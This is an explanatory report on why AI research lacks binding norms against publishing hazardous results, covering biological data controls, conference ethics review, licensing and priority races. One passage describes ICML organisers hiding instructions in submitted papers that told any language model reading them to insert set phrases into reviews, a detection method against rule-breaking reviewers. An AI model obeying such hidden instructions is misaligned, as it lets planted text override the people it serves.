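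Ovadya and Whittlestone distinguish a product hazard, where research yields software that people can use directly for harm, from a data hazard, where it yields details or code that a moderately skilled person could turn to harm. Withholding code and weights addresses both. The last step to a finished product can matter a great deal. Researchers could generate realistic fake faces for well over a year before websites let anyone do it without technical skill. By 2019, a technique for changing a speaker's expression in live video had existed for three years without becoming an easy-to-use product.

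Restricting outputs does not address an attention hazard, where the danger is that people learn something is possible. For example, the central idea of the drug-discovery study fits in a sentence, and describing it could alert chemists to the danger but also give someone else the idea. Urbina and colleagues published a warning and recommended that developers offer models through a controlled online interface, with code and data available on request. These measures restrict outputs but leave the idea public.

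Such a rule is also far too broad on its own, since most model weights are harmless, and it becomes less effective as AI gets better at programming. Tadepalli reports that, since 2023, the length of software and research tasks that leading models complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every 131 days, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. If an agent can turn a detailed paper into working code, withholding the code protects less than it did in 2019. Withholding weights should stay effective for longer, because the agent's owner still has to pay for the training.

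### Why rare hazards produce many false alarms

Conferences could ask expert reviewers to pick out hazardous papers without a precise definition. But such papers are probably rare, so most of the papers flagged could be harmless. Suppose that a conference receives 10,000 papers, that 10 are hazardous, and that reviewers catch 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. They will flag 9 hazardous papers and about 500 harmless ones. Fewer than 2% of the flagged papers will be hazardous, even though the reviewers are right about 95% of the time.

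These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that each paper is either hazardous or harmless, which makes the reviewers' job easier than it would be in practice. Still, the problem doesn't depend much on the details. True alarms would equal false ones only if reviewers wrongly flagged fewer than one harmless paper in a thousand.

False alarms are a serious objection to automatic penalties but a weak one to requiring review. If each alarm leads to an hour's discussion, the conference spends about 500 hours to find nine hazardous papers, which seems worthwhile. If each leads to a six-month delay or a fine, around 500 teams are penalized over harmless papers. A second panel of equal skill would help, leaving 8 hazardous papers and about 25 harmless ones, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first panel's. The same confusing papers would probably mislead both.

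Reviewing a narrower field also helps. If all 10 hazardous papers were in a speciality of 200 papers, and the reviewers checked only that speciality, they would correctly flag 9 papers and wrongly flag about 10.

### Models trained on biological data

Biology may be one field where hazardous AI research can be defined in advance. Some AI models learn from DNA or protein sequences much as language models learn from text, and scientists use them to design proteins and predict the effects of mutations. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that, unlike a chatbot, these models cannot recognise intent or refuse a request. Most protection therefore has to come from outside the model, such as controls on its data or users.

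Data look like a promising place to draw the line. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* suggests that progress in these models depends more on the availability and quality of data than on computing power. Some developers have already excluded viral data from training. The developers of Evo 2, the Arc Institute's DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, report that Evo 2 then did poorly on tasks about viruses that infect humans. ESM3, a protein model, also did worse on virus tasks after its developers excluded viral proteins.

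Both teams defined a hazardous category before training, applied it to a huge dataset and weakened the ability that worried them. But when some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained Evo 2 further on human-infecting viruses, its predictions about such viruses improved. Anyone with the weights and suitable data could try the same, so leaving data out of one model works best if the data are hard to get.

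That is the reasoning behind proposals to grade data by risk. In 2025 more than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a conference marking fifty years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. Bloomfield and colleagues then proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels:

- Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions.
- Level 1 covers data from which a model could learn the general make-up of viruses that infect eukaryotes.
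- Level 2 covers data on certain traits of animal viruses, such as which species they can infect.
- Level 3 covers data on how viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease and resist immunity or treatment.
- Level 4 covers data on variants in which those dangers are greater than in known natural strains.

Controls tighten with each level. At level 1 a data provider would manage access and keep logs, at level 2 it would also verify users' identities, and at level 3 it would approve each use. Researchers using data at the top two levels would run their code on a secure system and take away only results that had passed a check. The scheme applies only to newly created data and would lift restrictions on data about pathogens causing a major outbreak.

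The levels place experimental data on what viruses do above plain genetic sequences because Bloomfield and colleagues expect the most dangerous abilities to require such data. But they acknowledge that some models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will thrive. If models generalise well enough from sequences, the levels will need revising.

Their wording also shows how hard it is to avoid judgement calls. They criticise American rules as too vague for requiring scientists to judge whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", yet their own definitions of levels 1 to 4 use the same phrase. They want an independent board to replace the phrase with lists of virus families, data types and quantities. That seems achievable for viruses, but an equivalent list for network designs or training methods is much harder to imagine.

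Similarly, a RAND report from August 2026 recommends tiered access to the datasets most open to misuse, so that legitimate scientists can use them, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Axios adds that limiting public access could slow science. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) applies controlled access to the models, and RAND has helped build an index that grades such tools by risk.

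The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey in which only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. It also cites a study that rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse. Of those high-risk tools, 61.5% were fully open source, so about one in seven of the highest-performing tools was both high-risk and freely available.

Epoch AI found much the same in a larger count. Of 1,196 models released since September 2024, 3.2% had any documented safeguard. The figure was 95% for the leading general-purpose language models in the database and 1.4% for the rest. Models without documented safeguards aren't necessarily dangerous, since many do things such as designing small drug molecules, and developers may have taken precautions without documenting them. The count also doesn't measure whether the safeguards work.

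Even so, the difficulty of defining hazardous research probably doesn't fully explain the low numbers. Evo 2's developers defined a category of hazardous data and excluded it, and others who train on viral sequences could do the same. Hazards are much harder to define for developers of general methods. Most publicly documented biological models also come from universities, which AI companies' safety policies don't cover.

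## Who could penalise an AI researcher for publishing something hazardous?

To penalise researchers for publishing hazardous work, an institution would have to control something they need, such as permission to work, a place to publish, a grant or a job. No institution in AI controls anything that every researcher needs, though some have more power than they have chosen to use.

### Licences

In a licensed profession, a regulator decides who may enter and can remove people who break its rules. Removal can end a career, so the threat of it influences many people who never face a hearing. In Britain, doctors must be registered with their regulator, the General Medical Council (GMC), to practise.

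The GMC struck Andrew Wakefield off that register in May 2010. Twelve years earlier, Wakefield and several colleagues had published a paper in *The Lancet* that described 12 children and suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Larger studies found no link, but many parents refused the vaccine. The GMC found Wakefield guilty of serious professional misconduct, partly for putting children through invasive tests without proper ethical approval and for failing to disclose money connected with a planned lawsuit against the vaccine's makers.

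Even this case shows how weakly a licence controls publication. The GMC penalised Wakefield long after the damage was done, and for dishonesty and his treatment of patients rather than for the paper's effect on vaccination. By then he was living in the United States, where he kept campaigning against vaccines. A regulator would have even less to act on if someone published an accurate but dangerous result without lying or mistreating anyone.

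Software engineers have mostly avoided licensing. In 1998 Texas became the first American state to license them. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computing professionals, opposed licensing the following year. It thought that the field had no settled body of knowledge to base a licence on, and that licensing would give the public false assurance that software was safe. In 2000 it left a joint project with another professional body, the IEEE Computer Society, because it believed the project was leading towards licensing.

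Supporters carried on without the ACM. Ten licensing boards backed a national exam in software engineering, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*. The engineering society NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) lists the Texas board among its developers. NCEES, the council that runs America's engineering exams, first offered it in 2013. Only 81 candidates took it in its first five sittings, and 19 registered for the sixth, in April 2018. NCEES reviews any exam that has fewer than 50 first-time candidates twice in a row, and it dropped this one after April 2019.

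IEEE-USA InSight attributes part of the shortfall to a general engineering exam that candidates had to pass first, because many competent programmers had the wrong background for it. The larger reason is probably that few of them needed a licence. American states generally don't require one for engineers who work on their own employer's products, and software companies did not ask for licences when hiring.

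In 2019 the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk AI systems, arguing that society licenses doctors and lawyers but not the people who build machines to assist or replace them. The better-known proposals since then would license companies. For example, the framework that the American senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published in 2023 would require developers of advanced models to register with an oversight body. A company licence could set conditions on releasing models, but it would not cover a doctoral student who publishes a new method.

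The ACM's old objection also applies to hazardous research. An examiner would need to know which results a competent researcher would withhold, and AI researchers don't agree on that.

The lack of licences explains little about why AI has no binding publication norm. Physicists, biologists and cryptographers don't need a licence to do research either, but physicists came under binding restrictions on nuclear research, and biologists who take government money for work on dangerous pathogens have to accept conditions on it.

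### Ethics review at NeurIPS

Conferences look more promising as enforcers. Academic AI researchers build their careers on papers at NeurIPS and ICML, much as other scientists do on journal articles, so a rejection sets them back.

For its 2020 conference, NeurIPS required all authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact, both good and bad. It also warned that it might reject a paper on ethical grounds whatever its scientific quality. VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts* (2020) reported that if technical reviewers flagged a paper, it would need a positive assessment from a second set of reviewers with expertise in ethics to be accepted. Thirteen papers with strong technical reviews went to these ethics reviewers. The conference rejected four for ethical reasons and accepted seven on conditions, such as a clearer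 discussion of the risks.

Four rejections is very few for a conference that receives thousands of papers, but it shows that NeurIPS could reject good science on ethical grounds. It has since presented ethics review more as education. In 2021 it replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that includes a question about negative social impact. That year's organisers wrote in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) that they wanted "not to police submissions, but instead to prompt reflection".

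Technical reviewers flagged 265 of the 9,122 papers submitted in 2021, or about 3%. The organisers accepted eight papers on ethical conditions, and all eight eventually appeared. They rejected one paper from the main programme on ethical grounds because they thought its authors could not make the necessary changes before the final deadline. Another paper was rejected from a separate programme for datasets, partly for ethical reasons.

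Many of the concerns had little to do with hazard. Reviewers flagged 52 papers for inappropriate applications or impact, but they flagged another 47 for problems such as plagiarism and 28 over legal matters such as copyright. The cases closest to dual-use research included generators of realistic fake text, faces and voices, and attacks on systems in public use that the authors had not properly disclosed to the operator before publishing. In many cases the ethics reviewers only asked for more discussion in the paper, which does nothing to stop a dangerous method from spreading.

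The reviewers were also inconsistent. In an experiment, NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two independent committees. One flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were flagged by both. If the committees had flagged papers at random, the expected overlap would have been about 0.6 papers (23 × 22 ÷ 882), so their choices were not purely random. Still, whether a paper received an ethics review depended largely on who read it.

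Ethics reviewers also disagreed with each other about whether a paper had any ethical issue, in about a quarter of the cases where two of them read the same one. Bengio and colleagues searched for keywords late in the process and found papers that the technical reviewers had missed, including some on surveillance.

More formal scoring might help a little. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) suggested weighting each type of risk by severity. Each reviewer would rate each risk's likelihood from 0 to 5, multiply that rating by the risk's weight and add up the results. If the reviewers' average total exceeded a set threshold, the venue could reject the paper, send it to outside experts or impose stricter conditions. Researchers would at least know the rule in advance, but reviewers who can't agree on whether a paper has an ethical issue will probably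 not agree on its score.

Reviewers flagged more papers in 2022 than before. In *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) counted 419 in the main programme, of which 103 had no apparent ethical issue. Reviewers also flagged 81 dataset submissions and confirmed issues in 31. The ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for four of those, but left the decision to others. They wanted norms that would guide and educate authors about harms and dual uses, and explicitly preferred this to penalties, partly because laws and ethical standards differ between countries, which makes a uniform penalty hard to apply fairly.

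### What the conferences threaten now

The penalties in the current rules look severe. Under its handbook for authors and reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) can revoke a paper's publication, bar its authors from future meetings, tell their institutions and share their names with other conferences. In its code of ethics, the conference rules out research whose main aim is to make weapons more lethal and asks authors to release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct.

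In practice, the conference is reluctant to use these powers over hazardous research. Ethics reviewers can advise but cannot reject a paper; only the programme chairs can do that, in extreme cases. NeurIPS (2026) told prospective ethics reviewers that theirs "is not a disciplinary or punitive process", and that authors whose papers were rejected in the past had received guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit. In its handbook, the conference also asks technical reviewers to reward authors for being open about possible harm. This encourages honesty but makes the disclosure a poor basis for penalties.

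The same code also encourages release, because it calls for enough information to reproduce the results, which may include source code, data or model weights. An author can satisfy this with a description alone, so the two demands don't strictly conflict. But the code sets no threshold for how much to withhold, and reviewers can check reproducibility more easily than danger.

ICML still requires an impact statement, but its 2026 call for papers supplies a stock sentence, which authors may use word for word, stating that none of the work's potential consequences needs highlighting. As at NeurIPS, the chairs may reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases. Under ICML's *Research Ethics* guidelines, authors should discuss risks directly associated with their methods, but need not deal comprehensively with the risks of general-purpose methods that others apply in unforeseeable or speculative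 ways. This is fair, because authors cannot predict every use of a network design, but it also excuses work like the transformer paper, which had larger consequences than almost any work with a foreseeable misuse.

Conferences can penalise researchers, as ICML did in 2026. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) describes how the organisers caught reviewers who had used language models after agreeing not to. They hid an instruction in each submitted paper telling any language model that read it to include two specific phrases in the review, and a person checked every suspicious review. The organisers found 795 reviews that broke the agreement, written by 506 reviewers. They rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the author who had to review in exchange for submitting the paper had broken the agreement.

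That is more than a hundred times the number of papers NeurIPS rejected on ethical grounds in 2020. The ICML reviewers had accepted a clear rule beforehand, and the organisers could prove a breach without judging anyone's intentions or the quality of the review. A rule against hazardous papers would currently have neither advantage. The organisers were also defending the conference's own peer review, and they could repair some of the damage by deleting the reviews. Rejecting a hazardous paper doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

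### Ways round a rejection

Researchers who post a paper early usually use arXiv, a free online archive. Its moderators check that submissions are scholarly and on topic, but they do not peer-review them. NeurIPS and ICML both let authors post there before a decision, so a paper may already be public when an ethics reviewer reads it. The conference can still reject the paper, which hurts a student who needs a job, but rejection does not remove a result that has already been posted.

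Researchers usually share code and weights through separate hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, which can remove files. In 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from an internet forum known for abuse, but copies remained available elsewhere. A host can make a model harder to find and reduce its creator's audience, but it acts only after release, and nobody has to use any particular host.

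Companies need conferences even less. OpenAI released GPT-2 without submitting it to anyone for acceptance. A blog post from a company with a famous product and millions of readers may attract more attention than a conference paper.

Pressure from colleagues can sometimes stop a formal publication. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute recalls that in 2020 researchers campaigned for the publisher Springer to withdraw a paper it was expected to publish, which claimed to predict criminality from people's faces. The paper did not appear. But the campaign needed a named paper, a publisher that cared about its reputation and enough time before publication. None of these exist when a researcher posts a file on a personal website without notice.

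### How medical journals made trial registration stick

Medical journals faced a similar problem with clinical trials and had more success. A drug company could run several trials of a medicine, publish the favourable ones and withhold the rest. Doctors who read the journals would then overestimate how well the drug worked. Registration makes this harder by listing each trial and its plan in a public database before the results are known. A 1997 US law required registration for some trials of treatments for serious diseases, but many sponsors ignored it.

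In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members included the editors of *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that its journals would stop publishing unregistered trials. From 1 July 2005, researchers starting a trial had to register it before enrolling the first patient. Researchers with trials already under way had until 13 September to register them.

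*Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) reports that the main American registry grew from 13,153 entries before the deadline to 22,714 after it, an increase of 73% in about five months. Some sponsors filled in their entries vaguely, so the count overstates how much the public learned. Even so, the editors had persuaded people to register more than 9,500 trials without any power to fine or prosecute.

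The threat worked because the researchers and companies running trials badly wanted to appear in those journals. Doctors read them, and companies could use a published trial to promote a drug. The editors also adopted the rule together, so a journal that enforced it did not lose good papers to a rival that ignored it. Registration cost little, and an editor could check it by looking up a date. And a researcher who might want to publish in 2008 had to register in 2005, before knowing whether the results would be worth publishing.

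Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, describe how researchers at first resisted registration as an admission that nobody trusted them, but over roughly a decade came to see it as a sign of quality. Castellacci and colleagues attribute the change largely to leading journals requiring and displaying registration.

Acting together isn't enough, however. Castellacci and colleagues also note that, since 2023, every major publisher has begun requiring authors to disclose their use of AI. In the fields where anyone has measured compliance, only 1% to 2% of papers contain such a disclosure, although many more authors use AI. Editors can't easily detect an omission, and authors have a reason not to disclose. In one study, readers who learned that an author had used AI rated the manuscript 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale.

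Statements about hazards, like statements about AI use, are weak because they depend on authors volunteering something that may count against them. NeurIPS, ICML and other leading conferences could come closer to trial registration by agreeing to consider a paper in certain sensitive areas only if its authors had obtained a pre-publication review before posting it anywhere. The reviewers would issue a dated record, which a conference could check against the date of the first public version. Researchers would then have a reason to seek review while it could still make a difference.

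The conferences would have to define the sensitive areas and reverse their permissive rules on early posting, at least for those areas. They would also have to act together. Each now has its own code, and ECML PKDD, a European conference, reserves the right to refuse work that violates its guidelines. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* also treats the adoption of its proposed code as a coordination problem, because whoever adopts a demanding standard first is at a disadvantage.

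Requiring review before release would probably meet more resistance in AI than the medical editors met when they required trial registration. Registration required scientists to disclose more, and most of them already valued openness. Review would delay publication in a field where people have boycotted a journal for charging its readers. Drug companies also had no easy substitute for publishing in the medical editors' journals, whereas an AI company that dislikes a conference's conditions can publish on its own website.

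### Universities, funders and employers

The remaining candidates are the organisations that pay for research. Their power depends on where researchers work, and AI research has shifted towards industry. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023), in *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, found that about 70% of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Industry also built 96% of the largest models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* attributes nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024 to industry.

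These figures measure different things. Academics still contribute to most conference papers, so a rule that bound only universities would cover much of the work on methods but miss nearly all the largest models. A rule that bound only companies would miss much of the methods work and many of the specialised biological models that come from universities.

**Universities** can discipline their staff and take away students, equipment and laboratory space. But their ethics boards mainly protect the people who take part in experiments. Under American federal rules, these boards are not supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. A project that trains a model on public data may therefore need no approval, whatever someone could later do with the model. Luccioni and colleagues write that NeurIPS did not make board approval compulsory because access to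 such boards varies greatly between countries.

**Funders** have more power over the people they pay. Castellacci and colleagues point out that national bodies such as Germany's DFG and France's ANR can attach conditions to grants, which makes their guidance on the use of AI enforceable in a way that publishers' policies are not. They could also attach conditions about hazardous results. Stanford has tried something similar by making some internal grants conditional on an ethics and society review before the research begins. Luccioni and colleagues report that Stanford, Microsoft and DeepMind cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus for their own reviews, so a conference can have influence beyond the papers it rejects. However, grant conditions don't reach companies that spend their own money, or hobbyists.

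**Employers** have the most direct power, since they can read a paper before release and dismiss anyone who publishes it without permission. This helps against a reckless employee, but not when the employer itself wants to publish, and the company usually makes that decision for a large model. Researchers with skills that several companies want can also look for an employer with looser restrictions.

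The Montreal AI Ethics Institute attributed the lack of norms to this division. It argued that people develop and fund AI in such varied ways that the field's publication norms have become fragmented and often contradictory, and it called for a standard approach across many jurisdictions. The description seems accurate, but it can't be the whole explanation. Clinical trials also involve companies, universities and hospitals in many countries, and the medical editors' rule reached all of them because they all wanted to publish in the same few journals. A divided field can have a common rule if its members depend on a common institution, and AI's conferences used to be closer to such an institution than they are now.

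The institute also saw a danger in stricter rules. If leading venues rejected risky work, researchers might release it elsewhere, and a "black market" for research could develop where nobody offered criticism. Harmful work might then become more dangerous because careful reviewers never saw it.

The paper gave two replies to its own warning. First, most people able to build advanced AI work for universities or companies and need recognised publications to advance their careers, so they would gain little from going underground. Second, work without a respected venue's approval would get less attention, whereas publication can make a bad paper seem legitimate and discourage outsiders from questioning it.

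The first reply fits a doctoral student better than a senior engineer at an AI company, whose salary doesn't depend on conference papers. The second is sound for weak science that needs a journal's reputation to be believed, such as the claim that criminality can be detected from faces. It is less convincing for software that works, because someone who wants to break into computers can test a program by running it, so it doesn't matter to them whether NeurIPS accepted the paper.

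The word "underground" also seems wrong for AI, because the alternative to a conference is usually a public website, where critics can find a rejected paper as easily as criminals can. If a conference were strict, researchers would more likely submit risky work elsewhere or not at all, and the conference would lose its chance to suggest safeguards.

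## What does a researcher lose by holding back a result?

AI researchers will probably face no penalty for publishing a hazardous result, but they can lose priority, the credit for being first, by holding it back. If they delay a paper for a safety review, someone else may publish the same result first.

### Why science rewards the first to publish

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of priority, the credit for being first to a discovery, in *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957). Scientists give their findings away, so they can't charge for them as an inventor charges for a patent. All they keep is recognition for having found them, which brings them jobs, grants and prizes. This helps explain why Newton and Leibniz fought so bitterly over who had invented calculus.

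The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David explained why such a harsh rule might make sense in *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994), and Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues gave much the same reasoning in *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge* (1996). Funders can't see how hard a scientist works, or tell bad luck from laziness, so they reward results. They also can't easily tell how close the losers of a race were, because a loser could copy the winner's paper and claim to have got there independently. So most of the reward goes to the winner, and a salary for teaching protects scientists who lose.

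Scientists get credit for a discovery only by publishing it, which encourages openness. But the same is true when the discovery is dangerous, so a researcher who withholds a hazardous result gets no credit for finding it.

A researcher loses less by delaying a result than by never publishing it, but a rival may publish first during the delay. Suppose a team finds a way to make AI agents much better at breaking into computers, and a rival has a 10% chance each month of finding and publishing the same thing. The team has a 90% chance of keeping its lead through the first month, about a 53% chance (0.9⁶) through six months, and about a 28% chance through a year. With three such rivals working independently, the chance of keeping the lead through six months falls to about 15%.

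How much the team loses by waiting six months for a safety review depends on how much credit goes to the loser of a race to publish. The team loses 47% of the credit it could expect if the loser gets nothing, but it loses little if the loser gets nearly as much as the winner.

### What losing a race costs

The best measurements come from structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require scientists to deposit each structure in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps it hidden for two to six months until the paper comes out. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, searched the database for structures that more than one team had deposited before any team's version became public. They found 1,611 of these races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects, and counted the first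 team to release its structure as the winner.

The losing papers received 21% fewer citations and were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. The loser still received 44% of the two papers' combined citations. Most of the citation gap came from where the papers appeared, since the difference was only 4% among papers in the same journal.

The scientists who lost also received 20% fewer citations for their later work, with a larger drop for novices (34%) than for veterans (16%). Well-known laboratories took 65% of the combined citations when they beat obscure ones, while obscure laboratories took only 46% when they beat well-known ones. A doctoral student therefore risks more by waiting than a famous laboratory does.

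Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists what they expected to happen. The biologists were far too pessimistic:

| | What biologists expected | What the database showed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing a race between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing after losing | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost | 59% | 21% |

Multiplying the first and last rows gives a rough expected loss of 16% of citations based on the biologists' beliefs and 0.6% based on the data. "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not," Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025). Some of the reluctance to delay may therefore rest on a mistake, and better information would be an easy way to reduce it.

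If the team's paper in the earlier example would earn 100 citations by coming first, a six-month wait lowers its expected citations to about 90 if the penalty for losing is 21%, about 72 if the penalty is the 59% that biologists fear, and 53 if the loser gets nothing.

But 90 is probably too optimistic for a team that withholds a hazardous result. The scientists who lost the race in the main comparison had finished their work, and most had submitted a paper, before their rivals' structures came out. Hill and Stein found that top journals rarely, if ever, accepted papers whose authors lost before submitting. Some scientists who lost at an earlier stage recovered by widening the project or building on the winner's findings, but they took 1.4 years longer to deposit their work. A team that delays submission until after a safety review is more like these scientists than those in the main comparison,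 who lost only 21%.

### How competition squeezes out careful work

The fear of losing a race also changes how people work before they publish. A companion study, *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), starts from the trade-off that each extra month improves a project but increases the risk that a rival will finish first. The most promising projects attract the most rivals, so scientists can be expected to rush those the most.

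They tested this with the same database, which includes objective quality measures for every structure, such as how fine a detail the experiment could detect. They estimated each protein's promise from facts available before the work began, such as the number of earlier papers about it. Structures near the top of this scale were 60% more likely to be part of a race than those near the bottom. Scientists also finished them more than two months faster, and the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

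To check whether promising proteins were simply harder to study, Hill and Stein looked at government-funded groups whose job was to map a wide range of proteins, and which published only about 20% of their structures in journals. In these groups, quality fell less as proteins became more promising, which suggests that competition was at least part of the cause. In a separate experiment with researchers from several fields, Hill and Stein led some to expect strong competition, and these researchers planned to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

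If scientists skimp on checks that protect their own reputations, they will probably skimp even more readily on a hazard review, which mainly protects strangers. Striking new capabilities tend to attract rivals, so the pressure to skip the review may be greatest for the results that most need it. Nobody seems to have measured whether competition affects hazard reviews this way. The government-funded groups are a hopeful sign because they suggest that scientists take more care when their jobs depend less on coming first.

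### Claiming credit in AI

AI researchers work on a faster schedule than structural biologists. Three leading conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, have deadlines spread through the year, so a team that misses one can usually try another within a few months. Most authors also post a preprint, a version of the paper released before peer review, and its date serves as their claim to priority.

The variational autoencoder, a method for generating images and other data, shows how close these races can be. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling posted *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* on 20 December 2013. On 16 January 2014 Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra posted a paper with essentially the same central idea. Both papers became famous, but the earlier one has several times as many citations. The 27-day lead may not explain the whole gap, because the earlier paper also has a clearer focus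 and a catchier presentation.

Universities and companies look at citations and conference papers when hiring, and applicants for American "extraordinary ability" visas can submit scholarly articles as one form of evidence. A student with two years left and one strong result has a lot to lose from a six-month delay, however much researchers lose on average.

Even a short delay can be unpopular. To keep peer review anonymous, the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs leading conferences on language AI, used to bar authors from posting a preprint under their own names from a month before the submission deadline until the decision. It dropped the rule in January 2024 after complaints that the rule held back authors in a fast-moving field. The rule delayed everyone equally and served a purpose most researchers support, so a delay for safety would probably meet at least as much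 resistance.

### Permission to publish as part of the pay

Companies face these pressures too, because many scientists want to publish badly enough to accept lower salaries in return. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern 1999; journal version 2004) surveyed biologists who were finishing their first research posts and looking for permanent jobs. It compared the salaries that different employers had offered to the same person, since the ablest scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom, which hides any trade-off between the two when different people are compared.

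Stern's sample contained 66 biologists with 166 job offers between them. Jobs that allowed publication paid about 25% less than jobs that didn't, but the difference disappeared when Stern ignored who had received each offer.

The evidence for that figure is limited. Only 123 of the offers had usable salary data, and more than 90% of the jobs allowed publication, so the estimate depends on perhaps a dozen jobs that forbade it. When Stern left out academic jobs, the difference was smaller and only marginally significant.

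Later surveys found that scientists vary widely in how much they value publishing. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, asked more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering about the trade-off between pay and publishing. Some would not give up publishing at almost any price, but more than a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for no extra pay. A company could therefore staff a secretive laboratory cheaply by hiring people who don't care about publishing. But *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach's survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, found that more able scientists tend to care more about it. It concluded that companies are unlikely to recruit the best scientists without letting them publish.

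In the 2010s, AI companies were competing for a small number of specialists, many of them professors. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. Cade Metz reported in *Wired* the next year that one of its founders, Wojciech Zaremba, had turned down offers of two or three times what he considered the market rate. OpenAI's mission and the other founders also attracted him, so publishing wasn't his only reason for turning down more money.

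Apple is the clearest case of a company changing its publication policy. It had long been secretive, and its AI researchers published little. In October 2015 Jack Clark reported for Bloomberg that this secrecy was making it harder for Apple to attract AI talent. A year later the company hired Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, to direct its AI research. Salakhutdinov announced at the NeurIPS conference in December 2016 that Apple's researchers could publish. Their first paper, released that month, described a way to make computer-generated training images more realistic and won a best-paper award at a leading computer-vision conference in 2017.

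Apple gave up less than the announcement might suggest, because it could still decide which results to release. A company can attract researchers by letting them publish and still keep a few results secret, as long as those researchers have enough other work to publish. Recruitment therefore explains why companies published so much, but not why they would refuse to withhold a few hazardous papers. Several companies have tightened their publication policies since 2025 and still employ leading researchers.

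### The mathematics races of 2026

Companies also race for credit. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said that OpenAI had taken up the method after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denied having seen that work, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, which needs no outside force, according to the mathematician Terence Tao's blog.

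Other contests were closer. On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long it takes to solve a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Anthropic posted its own refutation that month in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and said that an internal model had found the core algorithm on 16 October. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof of the famous conjecture VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released one later that day, according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

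Both companies evidently care about priority, even though neither needs citations to get a job or a grant. Being first presumably brings them publicity, investors and recruits. Anthropic's mention of 16 October makes sense only if the date of discovery matters as well as the date of release.

The contests also suggest that 10% a month is far too low for some AI research. If a rival has a 50% chance each month of matching the result, a team that waits six months keeps its lead less than 2% of the time. But two releases on the same day don't prove that two companies made a discovery at the same time, because one may have finished weeks earlier and published only when it heard that the other was about to.

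None of this shows that companies would race to publish hazardous work. A proof about fluids has no obvious criminal use, so nobody had to choose between safety and credit. Anthropic did submit its encryption results to outside review before publishing them, but that was an easy case because the attack was impractical and the company could still publish and take the credit. A harder test would be a result that a company believed would be both celebrated and dangerous, when a rival was close to finding it too. Outsiders may not know if a company has already withheld such a result.

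### Other fields race too

Priority explains why a single researcher is reluctant to wait, but it is a much weaker explanation for why AI has no common rule. Hill and Stein found more than 1,600 races among structural biologists, who still accepted a requirement to share their data. Competition was an obstacle, so the field compromised by requiring scientists to share a structure only when they publish it. In 1940, physicists racing to understand nuclear fission agreed to withhold papers on it, with a promise that authors would keep their credit.

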